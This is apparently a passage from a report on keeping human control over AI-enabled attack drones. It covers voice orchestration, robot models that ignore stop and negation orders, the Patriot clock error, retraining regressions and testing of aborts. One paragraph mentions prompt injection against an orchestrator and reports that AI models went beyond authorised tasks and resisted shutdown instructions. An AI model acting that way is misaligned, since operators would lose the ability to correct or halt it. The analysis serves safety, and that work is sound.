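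The new order conflicts with an earlier one, because the commander has already permitted attacks on armoured vehicles anywhere in the block. The controller needs a rule that the later, narrower order takes priority, and it must apply that rule to an attack in progress. If it checks for excluded areas only before starting an attack, it will spare the next vehicle but continue its attack on the tractor.

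Some orders don't match any command on the list. For example, the operator might want the drone to fly low past the tractor so that the driver notices it and leaves. The software should reject such an order and tell the operator, but a language model may pick the closest command instead.

### The Pentagon's competition for voice-controlled swarms

The United States is trying to buy software of this kind through a prize competition. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in offering up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The software has to turn a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. According to DIU (2026), companies compete in a series of sprints, and any that fails one drops out.

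Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the guidance to companies. The first is to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", and the second is to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second is much harder because the software has to keep checking a condition after the operator stops talking, and something has to recognise a threat. The guidance also requires the software to work when the radio link comes and goes, and to show operators realistically when they can reach their vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

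One reason to use spoken orders is that most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress, and troops want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, as Breaking Defense points out. Another is training. The Pentagon wants one ordinary servicemember, with no special course, to direct a whole group of vehicles, but each drone maker now supplies its own control software, and Ukraine alone uses around 400 types of drone, according to CSIS. An operator who could use plain language for all of them would have far fewer menus to learn, and could also state conditions and priorities that no button covers. Language has these advantages over typing and menus, but not over an abort button, which takes one second to press and requires no training.

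The Pentagon runs the competition largely in secret, and most public information about the entrants comes from unnamed sources. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* reports that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI are among a handful of companies selected, and that OpenAI is supporting a successful bid by Applied Intuition. OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' instructions into digital ones, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) also reports. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, expect to work on the whole project. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal. Google's submission succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after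 an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

The plan's five phases start with software alone, move on to real vehicles and "target-related awareness and sharing", and end with "launch to termination". Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should only translate orders, not control how the drones behave.

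The competition was supposed to take six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said it would publish the results once the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So there is still no public figure for how often any entrant's software correctly carries out orders, including orders to stop.

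Earlier demonstrations don't fill this gap. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) notes that one Navy programme used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and that another flew choreographed manoeuvres. In a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks after a human operator designated the targets. Voice control itself is not new. A company called Primordial reports field tests, carried out for the Army's special operations troops, of drones that respond to speech. Strachan describes an older Army research system that used statistical classifiers to infer soldiers' intentions from speech.

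### Robots that turn words directly into movement

The officials who spoke to Manson wanted to avoid a design in which the same model interprets the order and controls the machine. Robotics researchers already build such systems, called vision-language-action models. Each is a single network that takes the camera image, the positions of the robot's joints and the text of the order, and outputs the next short stretch of movement. It can attempt orders that nobody anticipated, but it produces no intermediate command that a person or a program could check. A stop order is only another input, and it may not affect the movement.

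In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. They gave each kind of order from the same 200 starting positions, so only the words differed.

| Order | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The usual order | 6 | Completed the task in 75.5–96% of runs |
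| The order for a different task in the same kitchen | 2 | Completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs |
| No words at all | 6 | Moved in every run, and completed some task in 2.5–94% |
| Something impossible, such as "paint the cabinet red" | 2 | Moved in every run, and completed some task in 61% and 73% |
| Only "if no task is given do not move" | 6 | Moved in every run |

The words determined which task the robot did, but not whether it did anything. Three models completed more unwanted tasks when warned not to move than when given no warning. A fourth, SmolVLA, saw its success rate on proper orders fall from 75.5% to 1% when the warning came before them.

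A programmed switch could block all movement when there is no order, but it would not stop a system from acting on garbled speech. When the order was the nonsense string "xxx", five of the six models still completed some task in 34–86.5% of runs.

Jang and colleagues got better results from a gate outside the model. At the start of a task, the gate has the model plan its first movements twice, once with the order and once without any words. If the two plans differ no more than they would by chance, the order has presumably had no effect, and the gate keeps the arm still. With five of the six models, the gate kept the arm still in at least 96% of the runs with no real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of proper orders. With the sixth, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, it blocked 22% of proper orders and let through 34% of the "xxx" runs. The gate acts only at the start of a task, so it cannot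 stop one already under way.

Retraining was less reliable. The researchers added examples in which the order was empty or meaningless and the right response was to hold still. They retrained the model three times, changing only the random seed. None of the three models completed a task when it had no real order, but one kept its arm in place in 87.5–100% of such runs, another in 25–81% and the last in 1–57%. All three still completed some task in 66–70% of runs when the order named an object that wasn't there. A weapon maker who retrained a model to obey a stop would therefore have to test every new version, even if the training method had not changed.

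### Whether the models use the words at all

Other experiments suggest that some models depend little on the order. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received no instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot told to pick up the salad dressing made almost the same movement when researchers replaced the order with random letters. When they took the bottle away, it grasped at the empty spot. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that rewording the orders barely affected another model's success. That model may have understood the new wording, or it may have ignored the words altogether.

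These results seem to contradict the kitchen test, in which two models switched tasks nearly every time the order changed. A network probably learns to use words only when the picture alone doesn't show which task to do. All ten kitchen tasks start from the same scene, so a model can tell them apart only by the order. In another standard set of tests, each arrangement of objects goes with one task. Jang and colleagues cite an experiment on that set in which the order named a new object, and four models still went for the original one in 86.5–98.3% of trials. A drone trained on footage in which crews attacked every tank they saw might likewise attack a tank on sight, even when ordered to spare it.

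A model can still act competently on a misunderstood order. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), changed orders often triggered a different movement that the robot had learned in training, and a robot that had picked the wrong object still followed that object when it moved. A drone could likewise pursue the wrong vehicle competently. Good behaviour can also depend on a familiar view. In *LA4VLA* (2026), opposite orders produced clearly different movements with the usual picture, but not after the researchers replaced it with another picture of the same scene.

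Correcting a weapon in operation means giving it an order in the middle of a task, and the evidence on such orders is also discouraging. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes orders about what to do from orders about how to do it, such as which path to take. When researchers gave a robot orders about how to do a task while it was working, success generally did not improve, and frequent interventions lowered it substantially. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found two models fairly insensitive to rephrasing and to the mention of absent objects, but very sensitive to directional words. "Turn left" might therefore be a better emergency order than a sentence about a school, although a model that is sensitive to a word may still respond to it wrongly.

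### Orders about what not to do

Most corrections to a weapon tell it what not to do, such as "don't attack that", "stay out of there" or "anything but the bus". In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested negated orders such as "Give me a tool, except the knife". A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion. In simulation, the robot-control model π0.5 succeeded in 92.8% of runs with ordinary orders and 2.6% with negated ones. On a real robot arm, the rates were 91.6% and 12.4%, and the model failed all 50 negated trials of one cooking task.

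The fault was mostly fixable. Li and colleagues paired each negated order with ordinary orders that would satisfy it. For example, they paired "Place any food except the chips on the plate" with the orders for the hamburger and the fries. They then trained a small addition to the network so that the negated order would affect the network in the same way as one of the ordinary orders. After less than five hours of training, π0.5 followed 88.5% of negated orders in simulation and 88.8% on the real arm, and it followed ordinary orders about as well as before. Two other models improved less, to 57.8% and 63.3%. The researchers prepared the models for a known set of exclusions, so these figures are weaker evidence of how the models would handle an exclusion that an operator invents on the spot.

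These percentages would not apply directly to a drone, because they come from robot arms doing household tasks, mostly in simulation, and nobody has shown that a fielded weapon uses this type of model. But the cause Jang and colleagues propose could easily apply to drones. Each training recording starts with an order and ends when the robot has completed it, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contains no examples of holding back. Recordings of completed attacks would also lack such examples, so a drone trained on them would have the same problem.

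The results are much less relevant to software that only translates orders into fixed commands. In the closest test, Li and colleagues had a separate 2-billion-parameter model rewrite each order as a positive one before π0.5 received it. Success with negated orders rose from 2.6% to 55.7%, but success with ordinary orders fell from 92.8% to 71.6%, so the translator was introducing mistakes. The larger models available to the Pentagon's contractors would presumably do better.

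### Read-back, confirmation and a short command list

Pilots repeat a clearance to the air traffic controller, who corrects any mistake. An orchestrator can do the same, but it has to read back the command it is about to send, not the words it heard. If it repeats "hold fire on the vehicles near the school", the operator will agree without learning that it has interpreted "near" as within 500 metres. If it instead announces "no attacks within 500 metres of the school", or draws the circle on a map, the operator can see that the tractor is outside the protected area.

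The operator also needs an acknowledgement from the drone. If the language model runs on a computer beside the operator, it can read the order back correctly even when a jammer keeps the command from reaching the drone. The operator would then falsely assume they had control, which the competition's guidance warns about.

If the software misinterprets 5% of orders and operators notice 80% of the wrong read-backs, the drone carries out only 1% of orders wrongly. But as with alarms, an operator who has approved a few hundred correct read-backs may stop listening closely.

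A short command list limits the harm a misunderstanding can do. If the only spoken commands are "break off", "exclude area", "ask before each attack" and "return", then no misheard sentence can start an attack, and "Fire on the vehicles near the school" matches no command. The list also helps against prompt injection, a danger Strachan mentions, in which an enemy plants text that the language model treats as an order, for example in a report it reads. But the list reduces flexibility, which was a main reason for using language. One compromise is to carry out restricting orders at once and to require read-back and confirmation for any order that starts an attack or widens the drone's permission. Strachan similarly wants any authority passed to the software to be explicit, limited and reversible.

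The programmed controller has to enforce the list, because instructing the language model to stick to it is not enough. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, telling the models not to move stopped none of them, while a gate outside the model usually worked. AI laboratories have also reported language models that went beyond the task a user had authorised, and researchers have found that some models do not always comply with instructions to shut down.

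### The same correction by button and by voice

In the tractor case, the operator decides to call off the attack 14 seconds after the drone turns in. Pressing the button takes one second, sending the signal by radio takes another, and breaking off the attack takes two more. The eight-word order takes about 3.2 seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate. Suppose recognising and translating it takes 1.5 seconds, and read-back and confirmation take 5. Saying "abort" takes about a second, and a small program that listens only for that word takes another 0.3 seconds to recognise it.

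| Method | Command arrives | Attack broken off | Distance left, lock at 1,200 m | Distance left, lock at 800 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort button | 16 s | 18 s | 480 m | 80 m |
| Spoken "abort" | 16.3 s | 18.3 s | 468 m | 68 m |
| Full order, no confirmation | 19.7 s | 21.7 s | 332 m | Too late |
| Full order with read-back and confirmation | 24.7 s | 26.7 s | 132 m | Too late |

If the drone locks on at 1,200 metres and the link holds, even the slowest method, the confirmed order, arrives in time. But that order arrives when the drone is only 212 metres from the tractor, where the link is most likely to fail. If the drone locks on at 800 metres, only the button and the single word arrive in time to save the farmer.

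The button is also easier to test, because it has only one input. An operator under stress might phrase the order about the school in hundreds of ways, and testers can try only some of them.

The two methods work best in sequence. The operator first stops the attack with the button or a single word, then, while the drone circles, gives a one-sentence order not to attack the tractor again on the next pass. The delay for read-back doesn't endanger the farmer at that point, and the operator has time to correct 500 metres to 700.

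Whether an order works still depends on what it refers to. "Hold fire on the vehicles near the school" can work because it refers to a place, which the controller can check against the drone's position and a map. The more natural correction would be "Don't attack tractors." The language model could translate that into the right command, and the drone would still attack the tractor because its recognition network has classified it as an armoured vehicle.

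## Changing the system's behaviour after a fault is found

Engineers have to change the drone's classification software to stop it from mistaking tractors for armoured vehicles. They need to find the fault, correct it without breaking anything else, and get the new version to the weapon before the fault does more harm. When people wrote the faulty software by hand, the first two tasks can be easy, but a correct repair can still arrive too late.

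### The Patriot clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

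The clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second. The program had to convert this count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits for each number, so the conversion lost about 95 billionths of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was 0.3433 seconds.

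A Scud travels far in that time. The radar tracks a Scud by checking only a limited area around its predicted position. The error shifted this area by 7 metres after one hour, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours. At about 20 hours, the shift was large enough for the system to lose track of a Scud, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Engineers corrected the calculation and released new software on 16 February. On 21 February the Patriot office told users that very long run times could affect targeting, but it did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery that long. The software had to travel by air and road through a war zone, and it reached Dhahran on 26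 February, the day after the attack.

The engineers needed five days to produce the correction, and delivery took another ten. An order to restart the computer every few hours, a cruder remedy that was available all along, would have kept the error small. Restarting takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero.

The correction was exact, and GAO's staff could check it by doing the key calculations themselves. Finding the fault was harder than it should have been because American commanders, unlike the Israelis, had refused to attach data recorders to their batteries. They feared the recorders might shut the system down. Installing each of the six wartime software changes also put a battery out of action for at least one to two hours.

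### Repairing a trained network

Engineers have to start the repair with pictures, because they can't open the drone's network and find a line that makes it mistake a folded sprayer for a gun. They need the picture that scored 0.87 and many more like it, showing different tractors from different angles, in sun and in rain. If the drone had no communications link when it attacked, they may not have that original picture.

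Next, people label the pictures. A mistake here can make the fault worse. If a unit reported the burnt-out tractor as a destroyed tank and someone copies that label into the training data, the network will learn to repeat the error.

The engineers then retrain the system, either by continuing from the current parameters or by starting from scratch. They keep some of the tractor pictures out of the training data and use them to test the new version. They also have to rerun the old tests, because the new version may be unable to do something the old one could.

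Someone then has to approve the result. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires military organisations to check an AI system's performance before deployment and monitor it in operation. The instruction also requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. That rule is mainly about code written with AI tools, and it is less clear whether a retrained network counts as such a change.

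Finally, the unit has to install the new version on every drone, including those still in crates. If it updates only 40 of its 50 drones, the other ten will still attack the tractor, and the operators may not remember which drones they updated.

### Why a fix can break something else

A very simple recogniser shows how correcting one score can spoil another. Suppose it adds up three cues, each between 0 and 1:

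score = 0.5 × gun-like shape + 0.3 × box-like body + 0.2 × tracks.

The tractor scores 1 for its folded arm, 1 for its body and 0.35 for its wide tyres, giving a weighted total of 0.87. Retraining lowers the weight on the arm score from 0.5 to 0.4. The tractor's total falls to 0.77, below the attack threshold of 0.80, so the drone no longer attacks it. But the same change lowers the total for a tank in tall grass, which scores only 0.2 for its half-hidden tracks, from 0.84 to 0.74, so the drone no longer attacks the tank either.

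A real network has millions of parameters, so training has more room to lower one score without changing the other. But each parameter affects many pictures, and nobody can list the ones whose scores a change will push over the threshold. Programmed software has a milder form of this problem. Other code may depend on the line an engineer rewrites, but the engineer can search for that code.

The damage is worst when engineers train only on the new pictures, because training reduces the error on those pictures and does nothing to preserve how the network handles others. Researchers call the resulting loss forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix the old pictures back in, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) notes that retraining on old and new data together still leads to a high rate of regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the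 new one gets wrong.

An average can hide these regressions. Suppose testers run both versions on the same 10,000 pictures, and errors fall from 1,000 to 800.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

Suppose an updated image classifier corrects 500 of the old version's mistakes on a set of 10,000 pictures but makes 300 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the new mistakes negative flips and measures them as a share of all pictures, which is 3% here. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but more than a third of the remaining errors are on pictures the old version classified correctly. An operator who has learned where the old version fails will not be watching for these errors.

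An approver should also look at what the 300 pictures show. If they are all tanks that the drone now misses, the update may be acceptable. If ten of them are buses that the drone now mistakes for tanks, the update probably isn't acceptable, even though the total number of errors has fallen.

Measured regression rates can be higher than in this example. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a network on half of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then replaced it with a larger network trained on all 1,000. On the original 500 kinds, errors fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, yet 6.14% of the test pictures of those kinds went from right to wrong. For every 10,000 pictures, the new network fixed 937 mistakes and made 614 new ones. When the new network was no larger than the old one, errors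 rose to 28.40%, and 9.15% of pictures went from right to wrong.

Ricci and colleagues argue that each added category takes room from similar ones. In one of their tests, a new "dog" category interfered with "cat". A new category for tractors with folded sprayers might similarly interfere with "tank".

Their remedy is to favour the old categories during training and penalise the new network for departing from the old one where the old one was right. With the larger network, this cut the share of newly wrong pictures from 6.14% to 3.49%, and total errors on the old categories fell further, to 19.84%. Engineers can therefore prevent many regressions without giving up accuracy, but hundreds of regressions per 10,000 pictures remained. These networks were trained from scratch, which produces the most regressions. But even when the researchers retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network,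 on a different collection, 7.08% of pictures became newly wrong with ordinary training and 3.26% with the best version of their method.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds no signal that generally predicts which of a language model's correct answers will become wrong after an update. After an update to the model that interprets an operator's spoken orders, testers should therefore repeat all the old tests, including every stop order that used to work.

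### Editing a network directly

Instead of retraining, engineers can look for the parameters behind one kind of mistake and change only those. For a long time this worked poorly. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 repair methods on five image datasets. Some methods retrained the whole network, and others changed single layers or nodes. Methods fixed more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, and ten of those 11 involved retraining or fine-tuning the whole network.

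One method fixed 36.49% of a network's mistakes but introduced new ones on 12.39% of all the test pictures. The network seems to have got about a third of the pictures wrong to begin with, so the new mistakes nearly cancelled the repairs. Another method fixed more than 70% of the mistakes of a small network that reads digits, but only 2.62% of those of a larger network, and it badly damaged the largest one. You et al. cite an interview study in which practitioners said that industry was not using such methods, partly because they doubted that the methods worked.

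More recent results are better. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repairs vision transformers, a common type of image network. The program picks 472 parameters that seem to contribute to a particular mistake, such as labelling one kind of object as another. It then tries new values for them and keeps the combinations that fix the most target mistakes while introducing the fewest errors into correct answers. A repair takes about eight minutes on a single graphics card. On pictures the program had not used, it fixed 74.7% of the targeted mistakes on average and made 1.5% of previously correct answers wrong.

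A repair that spoils only a small percentage of correct answers can still spoil more answers than the number of mistakes it was meant to fix. In the case with the highest repair rate, the program fixed 20 of 21 target mistakes but spoiled 0.9% of about 9,100 correct answers, or roughly 80. In the case with the most damage, it fixed about 12 of 13 and spoiled nearly 500. The repair may also have corrected some other mistakes by accident, so the net effect is unclear. A commander might accept a drone that misses 80 more tanks if it no longer mistakes 20 tractors for tanks, but not one that now mistakes 80 buses for tanks.

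Provable repair adds a mathematical guarantee. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repaired small language networks that classify text, for instance as favourable or unfavourable. Their program looks for a small change to one layer that satisfies, for every text on a list,

(score of the right label) − (highest score of any other label) ≥ *m*.

*m* was 1 for the 47 to 108 texts that needed repair and 0.3 for another 200 to 800 that the repair was supposed to leave alone. Afterwards, the network classified every text in both groups correctly, but its accuracy on other ordinary texts fell from 98–99% to 84–93%. Without the protected texts, forgetting reduced accuracy on other texts to almost zero.

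The guarantee covers the listed texts and very slight variations of them. For the drone, it would cover the tractors in the engineers' folder but not a new one the drone encounters. Hsu and colleagues found that their repair also helped with unseen texts altered to deceive the network, but the repaired network still got between 31% and 56% of those wrong.

Direct editing is therefore most useful as a stopgap for one known mistake. The edited network needs the same tests as a retrained one, so an edit that takes eight minutes to compute saves little time if the testing takes a week. You et al. also tried running the old and repaired versions side by side and combining their answers, for example by averaging the scores. This reduced regressions and kept accuracy fairly high, but it doubles the computing, which may be too much for a drone with a cheap processor.

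### Quicker changes and what they cost

A commander who learns about the tractor in the morning cannot wait for any of this. The quicker options change what the drone is allowed to do with the network's scores. The times in this table are rough estimates for a drone whose makers let users change its settings.

| Change | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ground every drone of the type | Minutes | All of its attacks, good and bad |
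| Remove "armoured vehicle" from the permitted targets | Minutes | Every attack on a tank |
| Raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 | Minutes | Real targets that score between the two |
| Shrink the permitted area | Minutes to an hour | Targets outside the new area, where the enemy may shelter |
| Add a programmed rule around the network | Hours to days | Programming, testing and some lost targets |
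| Retrain the network | Days to months | New data, full testing and regressions |

Removing a target class helps only if the drone has other classes left. A drone that is also allowed to attack trucks and radar vehicles could continue to do so, but the one in this example may attack only armoured vehicles, so removing that class amounts to grounding it. Removal also does not protect the tractor if the network sometimes labels it as a truck.

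The effect of raising the threshold depends on how the network's scores are distributed. Suppose testers have pictures of 1,000 tanks and 100 tractors with folded sprayers. At a threshold of 0.80, the drone would attack 900 of the tanks and 40 of the tractors. At 0.90, it would attack 650 tanks and 25 tractors. The higher threshold would prevent 250 correct attacks, yet the drone would still attack most of the 40 tractors. It is hard to correct a network this way if it gives high scores to its mistakes.

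Shrinking the area is more dependable because the drone can measure its own position. Excluding one square kilometre of farmland would close off only about 6% of the 16-square-kilometre block. But this protects the farmer only while they are inside the excluded part, and tractors also use roads.

An added rule can target the fault more precisely. The tractor's folded arm resembles a gun from the angle at which the drone first saw it, but perhaps not from the side. A rule could therefore require a score above 0.80 from two directions at least 90 degrees apart. Flying a quarter circle around the target at a distance of 500 metres takes about 20 seconds, during which a real tank could reach cover or open fire. Engineers would also have to test the system on pictures of the tractor to check that it scores lower from the side.

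Such changes are safest when someone has worked them out beforehand. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how crews do this for Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of settings for the system's automatic behaviour, which the captain can then activate. A drone unit could likewise prepare a package for farmland at spraying time, with a higher threshold and the second look already tested. Activating it might take a minute, because the preparation and testing would already be done.

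The options also work in sequence. The commander could ground the drones for an hour, send them back up with the farmland package, and lift the restrictions once a retrained version has passed its tests. At Dhahran, regular restarts could have served as a temporary measure until the new software arrived.

### How long updates take

The US Navy has had to retrain underwater drones that recognise mines in sonar and camera images. Doug Beck, who then led the Defense Innovation Unit, said operators of one of these drones, the Lionfish, used to remove its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later (Taylor, 2024, *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*). Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an exercise in autumn 2023 cut update time from six months to a few days,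 a 97% reduction.

The Navy has since enlarged this effort, called Project AMMO. In April 2026, while its ships were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded the software company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*). Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) reports that retraining now takes 6 days, down from 12 months, and installing the new model on the vehicles takes another 6 days, down from 6 months.

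These are a seller's figures, although the six days for deployment fit the 2023 exercise. Neither Stone nor Domino says how accurate the updated networks are or how many old mines they no longer recognise. Regressions may matter less here than for one drone that has to work everywhere, because the Navy could keep separate Baltic and Hormuz versions and load the one it needs, although there is a risk of loading the wrong one.

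Ukraine has a huge store of footage for fast updates and a strong reason to make them, since Russia changes its camouflage and jamming in response to Ukrainian drones. But it is unclear how soon a corrected network reaches the front, as developers who mention a "next iteration" give no date. Small attack drones are easier to update because each flies only one successful attack, so a manufacturer can put the new version on the next batch without recalling a permanent fleet. The drones already in front-line stores would still carry the old version.

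The Navy's experience supports a broader argument that militaries can update trained systems faster than the programmed ones they replace. To teach a system to recognise a new mine, engineers collect sonar images of it, add them to the data and rerun the same training program. They don't have to work out what distinguishes the mine from a rock and write a rule for it. The argument is convincing for tasks like this, because a handwritten rule for sonar images might take years to develop and still perform worse.

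It is much weaker as a general claim about repair. The two six-day steps take 12 days if one follows the other. At Dhahran, the correction arrived 15 days after the first data on the fault, and the engineers took only five of those days. The Navy also gained much of its speed by changing the logistics. Before Project AMMO, software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance, and the vehicle had to return to the surface. Ending that arrangement would help ordinary programmed software just as much. Programmed repairs are also getting faster, now that the Pentagon encourages its developers to write code with AI.

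A repair's release date does not show when the repair can be trusted. Anyone with the Patriot's new code could check the clock calculation on paper, but finding out which abilities a retrained network has lost requires a large set of tests. The X-62A's engineers could fly a new version of an agent within hours because a safety pilot could take over and automatic limits restricted what the agent could do. An attack drone that loses its link has no pilot to take over, so more of the testing has to happen before the new version flies.

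### Learning during use

A drone that kept learning in flight would seem to avoid the wait for retraining. Feldman and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks which take days to train cannot adapt fast enough during a battle, and proposed systems that continuously adapt to their users. With such a system, an operator would abort an attack on a tractor once, and the drone would learn not to repeat it.

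When an operator aborts an attack, the drone records only that someone pressed the button, not why. The operator may have recognised a tractor, but may also have seen friendly troops near a real tank or lost the video for a moment. If the drone is trained to treat the object in every abort as something other than an armoured vehicle, it will gradually learn to ignore tanks. If it has no operator to learn from, it may have to use its own classifications as labels, and misclassifying one tractor then makes it more likely to misclassify the next. An enemy could exploit this by showing it decoys until its scores changed.

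Controlled repair also gives testers only one new version to examine. If 50 drones each adjusted themselves ten times a day, they would produce 500 versions a day, and each could have regressions that nobody had looked for. The drones would also be learning only from what they had recently flown over. If that was wheat fields with no tanks, they could easily forget how to recognise tanks.

A fault would then be harder to contain. When each drone has its own parameters, the fault may exist in three of them or in all 50. Investigators would also need the parameter values from the moment of the attack, and those may have been destroyed with the drone. Feldman and colleagues themselves want users to be able to confirm that a change made the system's behaviour more correct, and want a record that connects inputs to actions. Engineers can provide both more easily if the system learns on the ground.

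The drone could get some of the benefit of learning in flight without the danger by carrying a second copy of its network that learns but controls nothing, while the frozen copy keeps making the decisions. Whenever the two disagree, the drone would save the picture. Some pictures would be saved because the learning copy was wrong, but others might show tractors with folded sprayers, and the engineers could label them and add them to the next training set.

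## Testing whether an override works

After a drone's software is retrained on new data, somebody has to check that the operator can still stop the drone. One successful abort at a demonstration is weak evidence. Even after 20 successes in a row, the abort could plausibly fail one time in eight.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the abort works with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *p*ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99%, testers need enough trials that a less reliable abort would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

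0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

Testers who want 95% confidence that an override works at least 99% of the time need 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9%, they need 2,995. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate they want to rule out. If they decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they need more trials.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one failure allowed |
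|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

An abort that works 99.9% of the time still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs an abort that is much more reliable than the level being claimed.

The trials also have to vary in the ways that real missions do. Software usually does the same thing when it gets the same input, so pressing the button 299 times with the drone parked on a workbench is closer to one trial than to 299. That test would miss a fault like the Patriot's clock error, which took about 20 hours of running time to matter. Testers should vary the drone's speed, height, battery charge, running time and stage of attack, and their result holds only for the mix of conditions they tried.

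### The standard on US test ranges

US test ranges already have a minimum reliability requirement for one kind of override, the flight termination system. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. A US rule for space launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets the same figure.

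Demonstrating this in flight would take 2,995 terminations without a failure. The ranges instead treat the requirement as met if the system follows the standard's design rules, its components pass their tests, and the whole system passes a check before flight.

Testing parts separately makes the work manageable mainly because bench tests are quick. Suppose a command has to pass through a receiver, a battery-powered circuit and a valve that cuts off the fuel. If each part passes 2,995 tests without a failure, the results support the same claim as 2,995 tests of the whole chain, as long as the parts fail independently and nothing goes wrong where they connect. A bench that tests a receiver once a second can finish in 50 minutes, while 2,995 one-hour flights would take four months of flying day and night.

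Duplicating parts also reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose either of two identical circuits can end the flight, and each works 97% of the time, which takes only 99 trials to show. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of cases, which is within the allowed 0.1%. But a fault that disabled both circuits once in 1,000 flights would use up that whole allowance. The standard therefore calls for separate batteries, cables and connectors, and for the two circuits to be as far apart as the vehicle allows.

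Engineers also test parts under harsher conditions than they expect in flight. In one of the standard's examples, a reusable electronic part will fly ten times at temperatures between −10 and 30°C. A sample of the design has to survive 24 cycles between −34 and 71°C, plus 20 milder ones. If it does, engineers can trust the part at 30°C without thousands of tests at that temperature. They can't do this for a recognition network, because nobody knows how to rank pictures of tractors so that passing the hardest ones guarantees passing the rest. This is another reason to design the stop so that it doesn't depend on the network.

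Parts that work individually can still fail together, so the ranges also test the assembled system. If a system decides by itself when to end a flight, testers can fit its GPS antennas with covers that feed in a false flight path, then check that the system responds correctly. They also inject faults into the circuits that are meant to act when the signal or the power fails. The software has to tolerate a single flipped bit, a flood of random data and slightly low voltage. An independent team checks the software, and any later change needs the same checks and a new approval. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between command and termination.

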